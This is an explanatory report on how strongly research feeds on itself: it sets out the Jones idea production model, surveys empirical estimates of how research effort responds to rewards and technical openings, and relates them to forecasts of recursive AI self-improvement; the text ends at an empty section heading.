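# How strongly research feeds on itself: measured responses of investment to promising technologies and of progress to extra researchers, in computer science and other fields

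## The two measurements and the feedback loop they form

Research improves technology, and improving technology attracts research. A firm whose new chip sells well can pay for a larger laboratory, and a field with a recent breakthrough draws students and grants. Economists of innovation study how much research effort rises when a technology looks promising, and how much faster progress goes when more researchers work on it. Together, these two measurements give the strength of the feedback loop. A weak loop adds a little to progress that would have happened anyway, but if the loop is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating with no further help from outside.

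### Why forecasters of AI want the answers

The idea of a machine that designs better machines dates from the 1960s. In 1964, the early computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first smarter-than-human machine would "unquestionably" set off an "intelligence explosion", according to *When AI Builds AI* by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. AI researchers now use AI in their own work, and CSET finds that observers disagree about whether this is the early stages of Good's feedback loop or something more mundane.

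According to METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, some economic models predict that automated AI research could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months. METR also reports significant disagreement over what existing measurements of AI research ability imply. Part of the difficulty is that a test score shows whether a system can do a researcher's task, but not how much a million such systems would speed up the whole field. The best available evidence on that is what happened when fields gained human researchers.

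AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, has published lists of research questions that come close to these two. The closest is "Quantitatively model an intelligence explosion", a project in *Promising research projects* (2018). It describes a loop in which researchers' efforts produce scientific progress, progress produces better AI, and better AI makes research more efficient, because the researchers are themselves artificial. The loop did not exist in 2018, but close analogues of each part did, so the proposal was to "collect empirical measurements of proxies like these, for different parts of the hypothesized loop" and then model the speed of the whole. An earlier list, *Possible Empirical Investigations* (2015), includes "Estimate the change in inputs in mathematicians, scientists, or engineers", to be paired with estimates of how fast those fields advance. Together, these estimates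 would provide most of what is needed to answer the second question, how progress responds to extra researchers. Neither list includes the first question, how funding and careers respond to a technology's promise, which determines how strong the loop is while the researchers are still human.

### Elasticity and the Jones law

Both measurements are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one percent change in another, while everything else stays the same. If a household's income rises by 10 percent while prices stay the same, and it spends 5 percent more in restaurants, its restaurant spending has an income elasticity of 0.5. A constant elasticity is an exponent, so at 0.5, doubling income multiplies restaurant spending by 2 to the power 0.5, or about 1.41.

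For the link from research to progress, most of the literature uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

The left side is the growth rate of *A*, the technology level. *A* can be any measure of how good a technology is, as long as it makes sense to say that the measure has doubled. For an algorithm, *A* is usually the inverse of the computing needed for a fixed result. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on its basic training measure fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so *A* rose 700-fold.

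*E* is research effort, the amount of research done in a given period. It can be measured by the number of researchers, or by spending divided by their wages, since doubling the budget buys no extra research if wages also double. The constant θ sets the units and accounts for how easy the field is in general.

The exponent λ, called the crowding parameter, is the elasticity of the current growth rate to current effort. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles this year's progress. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number multiplies progress by only 1.41, because some researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results.

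The depletion parameter, β, describes how steeply growth falls as the technology improves. At β = 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate that a given number of researchers can sustain. At β = 0, a constant research force produces constant exponential growth, as in some older growth models. A negative β would mean that each advance made the next proportional advance easier. Past discoveries can still help researchers when β is positive. If β is between 0 and 1, the absolute size of each year's improvement rises with *A* for a given research force, but the percentage improvement falls.

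Jones wrote the equation for the productivity of a whole economy. Others have since applied it to computer hardware, crops and medicine, and *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applies it to software. Matching measurements of *A* and *E* are hard to find. Erdil and colleagues quote the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors on the price of light, a measure of output with a good historical record. Generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all helped lower that price, and Bloom's team could not work out whose research to count.

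### From effort to long-run progress

Suppose that effort grows at a steady rate, *g<sub>E</sub>*. Can the technology also grow at a steady rate, *g<sub>A</sub>*? It can if the right side of the equation stays constant, which means that growing effort must exactly offset depletion. The effort term grows at λ*g<sub>E</sub>* and the depletion term shrinks at β*g<sub>A</sub>*. Setting the two equal gives

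$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_E = r\, g_E$$

Economists call the ratio *r* = λ/β the returns to research. The growth rate of *A* tends towards *r* times *g<sub>E</sub>*. If *A* is growing faster than that, depletion outpaces the growth of effort and progress slows. If *A* is growing more slowly, the growth of effort outpaces depletion and progress speeds up. Along the steady path, each doubling of effort multiplies the technology level by 2 to the power *r*, which is 1.41 at *r* = 0.5, 2 at *r* = 1 and 4 at *r* = 2.

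The result also suggests a simple way to measure *r*, which is to divide the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of the research. Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates. It works best when both quantities are growing exponentially. It can mislead when λ is small, partly because growth may then take a long time to approach its long-run rate. With λ at 0.5 and effort growing by 4 percent a year, a small gap between the current growth rate and its long-run value takes about 35 years to halve.

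### Closing the loop

So far effort has grown for reasons of its own. Now let it respond to the technology with elasticity *e*, so that a 1 percent improvement in *A* raises effort by *e* percent:

$$E = Z A^{e}$$

Here *Z* stands for everything else that determines effort, such as the number of trained scientists, the general wealth of the economy and government policy. Substituting this into the Jones law gives

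$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta Z^{\lambda} A^{-(\beta - e\lambda)}$$

This is the same law with a smaller depletion parameter. Ideas still get harder to find at the same pace, but each improvement now attracts extra researchers, who offset part of the added difficulty.

If they more than make up for it, growth accelerates by itself. With *Z* fixed, the growth rate rises as *A* rises whenever *e*λ is larger than β, which is the same as

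$$e \times r > 1$$

The product *e* × *r* is the loop gain. Above the threshold, the growth rate is higher when the technology level is higher, with all outside inputs held fixed. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the more extreme case in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

Below the threshold the loop still does something. Let *Z* grow at a steady rate *g<sub>Z</sub>*, and repeat the earlier derivation with the smaller depletion parameter:

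$$g_A = \frac{r\, g_Z}{1 - e r}$$

Without feedback, progress would be *r* times *g<sub>Z</sub>*, so the loop multiplies progress by 1/(1 − *er*). Adding up the rounds of feedback gives the same factor. One percent more effort from outside eventually improves technology by *r* percent, which raises effort by another *er* percent, and each later round is *er* times the one before. The sum 1 + *er* + (*er*)² + … converges to 1/(1 − *er*) when the gain *er* is below 1.

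An example with invented numbers illustrates how much a loop's behavior depends on its strength. In this example, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, so *r* = 0.5, and outside causes raise effort by 4 percent a year.

| Loop gain (*e* × *r*) | Multiplier on outside growth | Long-run progress per year | Effect of each doubling of *A* on the growth rate if outside inputs stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 1 | 2.0% | falls by 50% |
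| 0.1 | 1.11 | 2.2% | falls by 46% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.0% | falls by 29% |
| 1.2 | none (no steady path) | keeps rising | rises by 15% |

With a gain of 0.1, the technology becomes 3.0 times better after fifty years on the steady path instead of 2.7 times, a difference too small for most measures of technology to detect.

At 0.5, the same fifty years bring a factor of 7.4. Half of all progress is then due to the feedback, but the feedback does not cause runaway growth. If the outside inputs were held constant, growth would still decline with every doubling, though more gently than before. The benefit also arrives slowly. If such a loop suddenly switched on in a field growing at 2 percent a year, growth would take about 55 years to reach 3 percent on its way to 4.

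At a gain of 1.2, the multiplier formula returns a negative number, which means that no steady path exists. If *A* starts out growing at 2 percent a year and outside inputs stay fixed, the first doubling takes 32 years, the second takes 28, and each later one takes 13 percent less time than the one before. The equation reaches infinity after 250 years. No real technology will do that, so the elasticities must change before then. A field with the same gain that starts out growing fifty times as fast would get there in five years. The gain determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but how soon anyone would notice depends as much on the starting growth rate.

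Small measurement errors matter a lot near the threshold of 1. A gain of 0.8 multiplies outside growth by 5 and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by 10, while a gain of 1.1 is above the threshold, where this multiplier no longer applies. An estimate of 0.9 ± 0.2 is compatible with all three.

The loop also creates a statistical problem. When a field has many researchers and fast progress, this proves little about what the researchers contributed, because the progress may have attracted them. Simple comparisons of years with more and less research are therefore unreliable. The problem affects the ratio of long-run growth rates less, since the derivation of *g<sub>A</sub>* = *r* × *g<sub>E</sub>* doesn't depend on why effort was growing. But the ratio is misleading if it leaves out an input. If cheaper computing also drove progress, for example by making experiments easier, then dividing by the growth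 in researchers alone attributes some of computing's contribution to the researchers.

### Human and artificial researchers

The algebra is the same whoever does the research, but *e* is a very different quantity in the two cases.

With human researchers, the loop starts when a better product raises expected profits. Higher profits lead to larger research budgets, which pay for more researchers, some of whom must first train for years. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of such a chain is the product of its elasticities, which shrinks quickly when they are fractions. Suppose, again with invented figures, that profits respond to quality with an elasticity of 0.5, spending responds to profits with 0.6, and real effort responds to spending with 0.7 because some of the money goes into higher wages. Then *e* is 0.21, and with *r* at 0.5 the gain is about 0.1, so the feedback is nearly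 invisible. Other chains can run in parallel, as when an AI company with more revenue also buys more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening, though they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the one through algorithms.

Artificial researchers cut out the payroll. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a companion article to the survey by Erdil and colleagues, sets out the simplest version. Let *A* be the number of human-equivalent research hours that a given amount of computation yields, and let AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, *c*. Then

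$$E = cA$$

and a 1 percent improvement in the software yields 1 percent more research on the same machines. That makes *e* exactly 1, so the loop gain is simply *r*, and everything depends on whether *r* exceeds 1. Epoch AI borrows the researcher Ajeya Cotra's names for the two outcomes, "foom" above the threshold and "fizzle" below it. Estimates of *r* for different fields fall on both sides. This is why Good's "unquestionably" was too strong: full automation raises *e*, but if *r* is low enough the progress still dies away.

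It is unclear how far *e* = 1 holds outside this model. Epoch AI points out that many measures of software progress track the cost of training a system or the amount of data it needs, rather than the cost of running an AI researcher. Some improvements give more copies of the same researcher and others give a better one, and nobody knows how many extra copies a given gain in quality is worth. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split *e* into two elasticities, the response of AI capabilities to algorithmic efficiency and the response of research effort to capabilities, and propose to measure each without first settling how intelligence works. Both groups also warn that the simple model overstates the feedback loop if testing an idea takes a lot of computing and better software does not reduce that computing much, because extra researchers would then have to wait for machines.

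The simplest model's assumption that the stock of computers is fixed errs in the other direction. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* distinguishes three loops: AI improves software, improves chip design, and, with robots, helps produce chips. The last two enlarge the stock of computers, so a software loop with a gain below 1 could still be part of a larger system that accelerates.

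A gain above 1 may also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of a process but not another. For example, a program might spend half its computing on each of two steps, with AI able to improve only the second. Early improvements to that step would help a good deal. But even if it came to need no computing at all, the whole program would be only twice as efficient, and well before then, further improvements to the step would almost stop feeding back into the research.

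## How research spending responds to expected rewards

With human researchers, the strength of the feedback loop depends partly on how much research responds to expected rewards. Economists have measured this response in medicine, energy and cars, where patents, clinical trials and drug approvals record what firms chose to work on. Nearly all of their estimates are positive, but the increase in invention from a 1 percent larger reward ranges from less than 0.1 percent to about 5 percent.

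### Separating the reward from the technology

A field's sales and its research tend to rise together, sometimes because a scientific advance raises both. Suppose biologists find a new way to attack a disease. Firms start more trials because the trials are now more likely to succeed, and the resulting drugs sell well. An economist who compared sales with trials would find a strong relationship even if no firm had considered the size of the market. Measuring how research responds to expected rewards therefore requires a change in rewards that is unrelated to what is technically possible.

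Population ageing provides such a change. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) used demographic trends in the United States to estimate how market size affects the number of new drugs. In an invented example, people in their fifties buy half of all heart drugs and almost no acne drugs. If a large generation reaches its fifties and raises the number of people that age by 20 percent, while drug use at each age stays the same, the market for heart drugs grows by 10 percent and the market for acne drugs barely changes. This growth results from births fifty years earlier, so no recent discovery in cardiology can have caused it. Subtracting the percentage change in new acne drugs from the percentage change in new heart drugs removes the effect of anything that influenced all drug research alike, such as better laboratory equipment. Dividing the difference by 10 percent gives the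 elasticity.

The calculation has to use the potential market, which depends on people's ages, instead of actual sales, because a good new drug raises its own sales. The estimate can still be wrong if science happened to advance fastest on the diseases of the growing age groups. Acemoglu and Linn report that their result generally remains when they control for earlier trends and for changes in the technology of drug research. The timing of firms' response is harder to determine, because they can foresee an ageing population decades ahead and may respond at any point.

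Sudden policy changes make the timing clearer. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) studied three US policies that made some vaccines more profitable. In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control recommended vaccinating all infants against hepatitis B. In 1993 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began to pay the full cost of flu vaccination. A federal compensation fund announced in 1986 protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. All three policies aimed to get or keep people vaccinated, and none followed a technical advance. The hepatitis B recommendation, for example, ended a decade of political argument about how to use a vaccine that had existed since 1981.

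Finkelstein measured the change in new clinical trials for the six affected diseases and subtracted the change for diseases that the policies did not affect. Vaccines share much of their underlying science, so a general advance would have raised trials in both groups and canceled out. Trials for the affected diseases were not already growing faster than the others before the policies. The estimate hardly changed when she limited the comparison group to diseases that the Institute of Medicine had judged technically promising.

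### Vaccines and drugs

Between 1983 and 1986, firms started an average of 0.5 trials a year for each affected disease. The policies added another 1.2 to 1.3 a year, about 2.5 times the original rate. The standard errors are 0.18 to 0.27, depending on the comparison group, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of an estimate. Trials rose about a year after the policies and stayed high until the data end in 1999, so firms were not merely starting planned trials early. For hepatitis B and flu, Finkelstein could also estimate the extra revenue firms expected, $518 million and $98 million a year respectively. Each extra dollar of expected annual revenue brought about 6 cents a year of extra research spending.

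Firms expected Medicare coverage to increase flu vaccination much more than it did, and they invested based on that larger expected reward. Vaccination among older Americans was already rising before Medicare covered it, and it rose at about the same rate afterwards.

The extra money went mainly to the last stage of research, trials in humans. Finkelstein found no clear increase in patents or in preclinical trials, which test a product on animals. But these estimates are imprecise, and the one for preclinical trials is compatible with anything from a fall by half to a near doubling. The quick response in human trials suggests that firms already had usable products they had set aside. People in the industry told her that firms routinely shelve vaccines with poor commercial prospects, and almost all of the response in the first three years came from firms that already sold vaccines. A stock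 of shelved products can run out, but trials were still high seven years later. By then, firms without a vaccine on the market accounted for a larger share of the increase.

More trials did not always lead to better technology. Approvals rose by 0.3 to 0.4 per disease per year, and only after a policy had been in force for at least seven years. The hepatitis B vaccine was already about 95 percent effective, and Finkelstein regards all of the extra $20 million a year of research on it as competition for existing sales. The best flu vaccine was only 58 percent effective, so there was more room for improvement. In 2003 regulators approved a nasal flu vaccine with 85 percent efficacy in healthy adults. Finkelstein credits the Medicare policy with this vaccine, though she is extrapolating from her estimates for approvals.

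For drugs, the estimates vary much more. Acemoglu and Linn find that a 1 percent larger potential market leads to about 5 percent more new non-generic drugs, an elasticity of about 5. An earlier abstract of theirs gives 4 to 6 percent for all new drugs, including generics. In *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015) find an elasticity of only 0.23 for new chemical entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient that nobody has sold before. If these elasticities held for large changes, doubling the market would multiply the number of new drugs by 32 at an elasticity of 5 and by 1.17 at 0.23.

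An elasticity of 1 is a natural benchmark because, if every drug needs the same revenue to cover its costs, a market that is 1 percent larger can support 1 percent more drugs. Dubois and colleagues consider a lower figure plausible because regulatory approval is becoming more expensive and the easier discoveries are running out. They estimate that one more new drug takes $2.5 billion of additional revenue. About half of that revenue goes to making and distributing drugs, which leaves about $1.25 billion, somewhat more than the $0.8 to $1 billion that accounting studies estimate a drug costs to develop.

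An elasticity as high as 5 is easier to explain as a temporary surge. Suppose one period's new drugs make up a fifth of all drugs on sale, and the market grows by 1 percent. To enlarge the whole range by 1 percent within that period, firms must launch 5 percent more drugs than usual. Once the range has caught up with the market, launches need to be only 1 percent higher than before the market grew. This explanation is a conjecture, but if it is right, an elasticity of 5 would greatly overstate the lasting response.

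Other policy changes have raised drug research. A study of Medicare Part D, which extended prescription drug coverage for older Americans, found an elasticity of about 2.8, according to the blog Healthcare Economist. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, examined China's national price negotiations, in which drug makers accept large price cuts in return for wider insurance coverage. Using vaccines, which the policy did not affect, as a comparison, they find that it added 0.56 clinical trials per disease a year. The larger number of insured patients seems to have more than made up for the lower prices.

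### Energy prices and cars

When fuel becomes more expensive, inventions that save or replace it become more valuable. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, applied this idea to US energy patents from 1970 to 1994, a period that includes the oil crises. He controlled for the usefulness of existing knowledge, which also raises patenting. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, report his short-run elasticity of energy patenting with respect to energy prices as 0.06.

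That figure is low partly because it covers only the immediate response. Popp assumes that inventors base their expectations on past prices, giving each year's price 0.83 times the weight of the following year's. A permanent price rise therefore keeps adding to patents for years. The weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.83), or 5.9, which implies a long-run elasticity of about 0.35. About half the effect arrives within four years. Popp's 1999 working paper of the same title used only the current and previous year's prices and found a combined elasticity of 0.59. Its explanation, which matches Finkelstein's, is that some of the first patents after the energy crisis probably covered ideas inventors already had but could not sell while energy was cheap.

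In national data like these, all the inventors face the same energy prices, so anything else that changed in the same years can distort the result. Aghion and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing 3,412 patent holders in the car industry between 1986 and 2005. Fuel taxes differ across countries, and firms differ in their exposure to each country's taxes. A firm that has taken out twice as many patents in the United States as in Germany probably expects to sell more in the United States, so American fuel prices get more weight in the fuel price index calculated for that firm. The weights use only patents from before 1986, so later inventions cannot affect them.

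In one study of car patents, a 1 percent higher fuel price raises patents on clean cars (electric, hybrid and hydrogen) by 0.97 percent (standard error 0.37) and lowers patents on combustion engines by 0.57 percent (standard error 0.15). The opposite signs help rule out a general boom in car research as the explanation. Electricity prices offer another check, because higher ones make electric cars more expensive to run and reduce clean-car patents by nearly as much as higher fuel prices raise them.

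The size of the response is less certain. Using fuel taxes instead of fuel prices gives an elasticity of 0.40 for clean cars (standard error 0.17). An alternative statistical method lowers the main estimate from 0.97 to 0.67, and gives about zero in a sample that starts in 1991.

Firms may also have moved research from one kind of car to another without doing more research overall. Given the 18,652 combustion patents and 6,419 clean ones in the data, a 1 percent higher fuel price would add about 62 clean patents and remove about 105 combustion patents, so total patenting would fall slightly. By 2005, when there were 60 clean patents for every 100 combustion patents, the gains and losses would roughly cancel out. An elasticity for one technology can therefore be large even if total research hardly changes. Inventors also do not move very freely into a favoured field. Dugoua and Gerarden, in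 *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, used changes in natural gas prices and found that most of the extra clean-electricity innovation came from inventors who already worked in that field.

### Why the estimates differ so much

| Study | Change in reward | Outcome | Response | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popp | US energy prices | Energy patents | Elasticity 0.06 in the short run, about 0.35 in the long run | 0.59 in the 1999 version |
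| Aghion and colleagues | Fuel prices, weighted by firm | Clean-car patents | Elasticity 0.97 | Standard error 0.37; 0.40 with fuel taxes alone |
| Dubois and colleagues | Expected drug market | New chemical entities | Elasticity 0.23 | Statistically significant |
| Medicare Part D study in Healthcare Economist | Wider drug coverage | New drug approvals | Elasticity about 2.8 | Statistically significant |
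| Acemoglu and Linn | Ageing of the US population | New non-generic drugs | Elasticity about 5 | 4 to 6 in an earlier version, with generics |
| Finkelstein | Three vaccine policies | New clinical trials | 1.2 to 1.3 extra trials per disease a year; 6 cents per dollar of expected revenue | Standard errors 0.18 to 0.27 trials; 5 to 6 cents |

The largest elasticity is about 80 times the smallest, partly because they measure responses to different things. The drug studies use market size, while Popp and Aghion et al. use fuel prices. A 1 percent rise in fuel prices may expand the expected market for electric cars by much more or much less than 1 percent. Without an estimate of that growth, nobody can convert a fuel-price elasticity into a market-size elasticity.

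The outcomes also come from different stages of the research process. Inventors can file a patent early and cheaply, whereas Finkelstein puts the expected cost of a clinical trial at $16.2 million, and only about 40 percent of vaccine trials end in approval. Estimates based on patents also depend on which patents are counted. When Aghion and colleagues combine clean-car patents with patents on fuel-efficient combustion engines, the elasticity drops to between 0.4 and 0.6. They note that Crabb and Johnson found a similar figure, about 0.4, for the US car industry using Popp's method.

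Time lags account for part of the spread in estimates. Popp's long-run elasticity is nearly six times his short-run one, and a study of vaccine approvals that stopped after six years would have found no effect. Lags make little difference in the car data, though, where the elasticity for clean patents stays between 0.88 and 1.10 whether the fuel prices are current or up to three years old.

The gap between 5 and 0.23 is the hardest to explain, because both figures relate new drugs to the size of the drug market. The studies do measure the market differently. Acemoglu and Linn rely on demographic change, while Seabright, Scott Morton and colleagues, in an earlier version of the paper by Dubois and colleagues, define the market as what patients, insurers and governments are willing to spend on a disease class during a patent's lifetime. The later estimate, 0.23, also uses data from a more recent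 period, when new drugs may have been harder to find. It fits better with what drugs cost to develop, which is a reason to give it more weight as a guide to lasting responses.

### Making research cheaper

Governments can also encourage research by lowering its cost, through tax credits or direct funding. Aghion and colleagues tested whether public research spending on energy-efficient transport affected car patents. The elasticity was close to zero for clean cars, at −0.005 (standard error 0.025), and 0.08 (standard error 0.03) for fuel-efficient combustion engines. The difference is probably because most of the public money was for energy efficiency.

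Both figures are far below the 0.97 for fuel prices, but the comparison is not fair. If public money pays for a small part of an industry's research, a 1 percent increase in that money lowers the industry's costs by much less than 1 percent. A tax credit applies to a firm's own research spending, so it could have a larger effect. Either kind of support enters the feedback loop only if better technology leads governments to offer more of it. Otherwise it belongs with the outside influences, *Z*.

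### From better technology to a larger reward

In all of these studies, something other than the technology changed the reward. In a feedback loop, the technology itself changes the reward, so estimating the loop requires a separate estimate of that effect. It also requires the response of research spending to the reward, and Finkelstein's 6 cents per dollar comes closest to that. Patents and new drugs are results of research, so an elasticity for them already includes some of the effect of research effort on progress. Multiplying it by *r*, the returns to research, would count that part twice.

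Imagine a medical product with sales of $1 billion a year, whose makers spend $100 million a year on research. If the technology for making it becomes 10 percent more productive and competition passes the whole saving on to buyers, the price falls by about 9 percent. If each 1 percent price cut raises the quantity sold by about 1.5 percent, buyers purchase about 15 percent more, and revenue rises by 4.9 percent, or $49 million. At 6 cents of research per extra dollar of revenue, research spending rises by $2.9 million, or 2.9 percent.

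A 10 percent improvement in technology has therefore raised research spending by about 3 percent. Some of that money may only pay for higher wages, so *e*, the elasticity of effort to technology, is about 0.3 at most. With *e* at 0.3 and *r* at 0.5, the loop gain (*e* × *r*) is 0.15, and feedback multiplies outside growth by 1.18. The gain would exceed 1 only if *r* were above 3.3. These results depend on the industry's existing research budget. If it were $50 million, the same $2.9 million would be twice as large a percentage increase, and the gain would be 0.3.

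If research spending responded with Acemoglu and Linn's elasticity of 5, *e* would rise to 2.5 and the gain to 1.25, enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research spending would then have to rise by 50 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. If production and distribution cost about half of revenue, as Dubois and colleagues assume, firms would have no profit left on the extra sales. They might still invest that much for a while in the hope of later growth.

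Improving a technology can even reduce the reward for further research. If a 1 percent price cut raised the quantity sold by only 0.8 percent, the same 10 percent improvement would reduce revenue by about 2 percent, and research spending would fall with it. An improvement can also leave little to improve, as happened with the hepatitis B vaccine. In a young market, however, an improvement can increase the reward, because a product that becomes good enough for a new use may gain customers who previously bought nothing. Since firms invest according to the revenue they expect, their spending can rise well before those customers arrive.

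## How researchers and funds respond to a technical opening

A new instrument or discovery makes some problems easier to solve, and researchers may take these up even if the reward for solving them has not changed. If progress in a technology regularly creates such openings, it attracts research effort this way as well as by raising profits. This response is hard to measure because few records show how promising a problem looked before anyone worked on it.

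Popp, whose energy-price estimates appear above, used patent citations to measure how promising each energy field was. Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so frequent citations suggest that the earlier work was useful. From these citations he estimated how much the existing stock of knowledge helped inventors in each field each year. A more useful stock led to significantly more patents, even after he accounted for energy prices.

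Useful knowledge may increase patenting in a field by attracting more inventors or by helping the same inventors produce more patents. Only the first is an increase in research effort. Distinguishing the two requires data on the people doing the research, because patent counts rise in both cases.

### Races to solve promising proteins

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used this archive to test whether more promising proteins attract more competition.

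They estimated each protein's scientific potential from facts that researchers knew before they started: the type of protein, the organism it comes from, the gene that codes for it, and how many papers already discussed it. These facts gave more than 4,000 possible predictors. They then used a statistical method that discards unhelpful predictors to forecast how the paper announcing the structure would rank by citations in its first three years. Human proteins and heavily studied proteins tended to rank higher. The forecasts explain only about 18 percent of the variation in actual rankings, so scientists in the field probably see larger differences in promise than the forecasts show.

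Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. They counted a race whenever one team released a structure after a rival had deposited its own version. About 6 percent of low-potential proteins involved a race. The rate for high-potential proteins was 3.8 percentage points higher, an increase of more than 60 percent.

Total effort rises by much less than 60 percent, because most proteins have only one team either way. If 10 races per 100 proteins mean 110 teams and 6 races mean 106, with two teams per race, the promising proteins have about 4 percent more teams. Those teams are also slightly larger, with an average of 4.75 people working directly on each of the most promising structures, compared with 4.5 on the least promising. Together, these differences imply about 10 percent more people per protein. The true figure is probably higher, since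 the archive has no record of teams that gave up early or of proteins that nobody solved.

Competition seems to make teams hurry. They finish high-potential structures about two and a half months (11 percent) sooner, counting from the day they X-ray the protein crystal. When Hill and Stein compare projects led by the same scientist, the gap shrinks to about six weeks and is no longer statistically significant. The measure also leaves out the time spent growing the crystal, which can be the slowest step.

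The effect on quality is clearer. High-potential structures score 0.7 standard deviations lower on an index of how precise the data are and how well the model fits them. A drop of that size would move a structure from the middle of the quality ranking to roughly the bottom quarter. Among projects led by the same scientist, the difference is still about 0.5 standard deviations.

The result hardly changes after controlling for the size and complexity of the structures, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because promising proteins are harder to solve. The relationship is also weaker among federally funded groups whose job is to solve a wide variety of structures, and who care less about publishing first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the relationship should be just as strong in those groups. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in several scientific fields, in which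 researchers who were told to imagine more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

Later teams usually recover most of the lost quality, but improving a structure normally requires a new experiment, which typically costs $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that researchers have spent $2.3 to $6.6 billion on such improvements since 1971, enough to replicate 19,000 to 55,000 structures. Some of the effort a promising problem attracts therefore goes into repeating work, which is one reason the crowding parameter λ can be below 1.

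### A cheap sensor for computer scientists

In November 2010 Microsoft launched the Kinect, a $150 device that let people control video games by moving their bodies. Within a week, a Spanish computer science student had written software that connected it to ordinary computers. Researchers in motion sensing, who teach machines to follow movement in three dimensions, had been using 3D cameras that cost $10,000 to $20,000 and writing complicated software to clean up the images. The Kinect did much of this cleanup automatically, and even a novice could use its output.

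Microsoft had designed the Kinect for gamers and at first tried to stop people from modifying it, so its arrival in laboratories was a surprise rather than a response to growing interest in motion sensing. Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, used this surprise as a natural experiment. They followed about 183,000 established researchers in computer science and electrical engineering from four years before the launch to four years after. Of these, 12,549 had already published on motion sensing and 9,590 first did so after the launch. Furman and Teodoridis compared both groups with researchers who had similar publication records before the launch.

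After the Kinect automated part of the specialists' work, their output rose by 9 percent relative to the comparison group, and they covered about 8 percent more topics a year. Those who had concentrated most on motion sensing broadened their work the most. One specialist, for example, adapted computer vision methods to diagnosing malaria and identifying tumours.

The newcomers changed much more. They published 65 percent more papers than their comparison group, covered 65 percent more topics and worked with 59 percent more new coauthors. One, who had studied sound waves, began combining audio with video to detect seizures in infants. Both groups' output began to rise in the first year after the launch.

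The newcomers' figures probably overstate the Kinect's effect. Furman and Teodoridis identified these researchers by the motion-sensing papers they published after the launch. Anyone whose output rose in those years, perhaps because their laboratory had grown, was more likely to publish such a paper and be counted as a newcomer. The newcomers also published 36 percent more on topics other than motion sensing. Furman and Teodoridis take this as evidence that the technology helped with all of their work, but researchers whose output was already rising would show the same pattern. The 9 percent figure for specialists is more reliable because they were already specialists before the Kinect existed.

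Outsiders often needed help to enter the field. Teodoridis (2018), in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, found that the cheap sensor reduced teams' need for motion-sensing specialists and brought in specialists from other areas, who joined through collaborators with broad knowledge.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of *e*. If no specialists left, the newcomers enlarged the pool of established motion-sensing researchers by 76 percent, or about 0.8 of a doubling. Over the same period, the price of a 3D sensor halved between six and seven times. Using the inverse of the price as the technology level gives an *e* of 0.12 to 0.14. With *r* at 0.5, the loop gain would be about 0.07, which is too weak to notice.

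The estimate could be too high or too low. Some newcomers would have entered without the Kinect, and only about 18 percent of newcomers' papers were on motion sensing, so the headcount overstates the increase in effort. But the camera was only part of a project's cost, and if the full cost fell by a factor of 5 instead of 70 or more, the same growth in the pool would imply an elasticity of about 0.35. The calculation also leaves out people who started their careers in motion sensing after the launch.

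### The cost of changing topic

A funder can try to redirect scientists by offering grants for particular topics. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied such offers from the US National Institutes of Health and found that it takes a substantial amount of expected funding to move a scientist even slightly away from their current work. Scientists have spent years building up knowledge, equipment and contacts that are less useful on another topic, and the grant has to make up for that loss.

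This seems inconsistent with thousands of researchers taking up motion sensing because of a $150 device. But the Kinect made switching itself easier, since newcomers no longer had to learn how to process 3D images. Also, fewer than 6 percent of the established researchers who had not worked on motion sensing before took it up, presumably those for whom switching was easiest. Attracting the next 6 percent would probably have taken a stronger incentive. Extrapolating from the response to a small opening may therefore overstate how many researchers a much larger one would attract.

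Investors can change direction more easily than researchers, because moving money to a new field requires no retraining. In *Venture Capital Investment Cycles*, Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2008) studied how venture capital firms in the United States responded to stock markets between 1975 and 1998. When stock market conditions for an industry improved, the firms with the most experience in that industry increased their investments the most. Their extra investments did not turn out significantly worse, which suggests that they were responding to real opportunities and not just following a fashion.

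Experienced venture capital investors thus responded strongly, as did inventors already working in clean electricity. But a stock market boom combines technical promise with expected profit, so we can't tell from it how investors would respond to promise alone. More venture capital also doesn't mean an equal increase in research, because start-ups spend part of the money on sales and production, and part of the rest may go into higher wages.

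### Movement between topics and growth in total research

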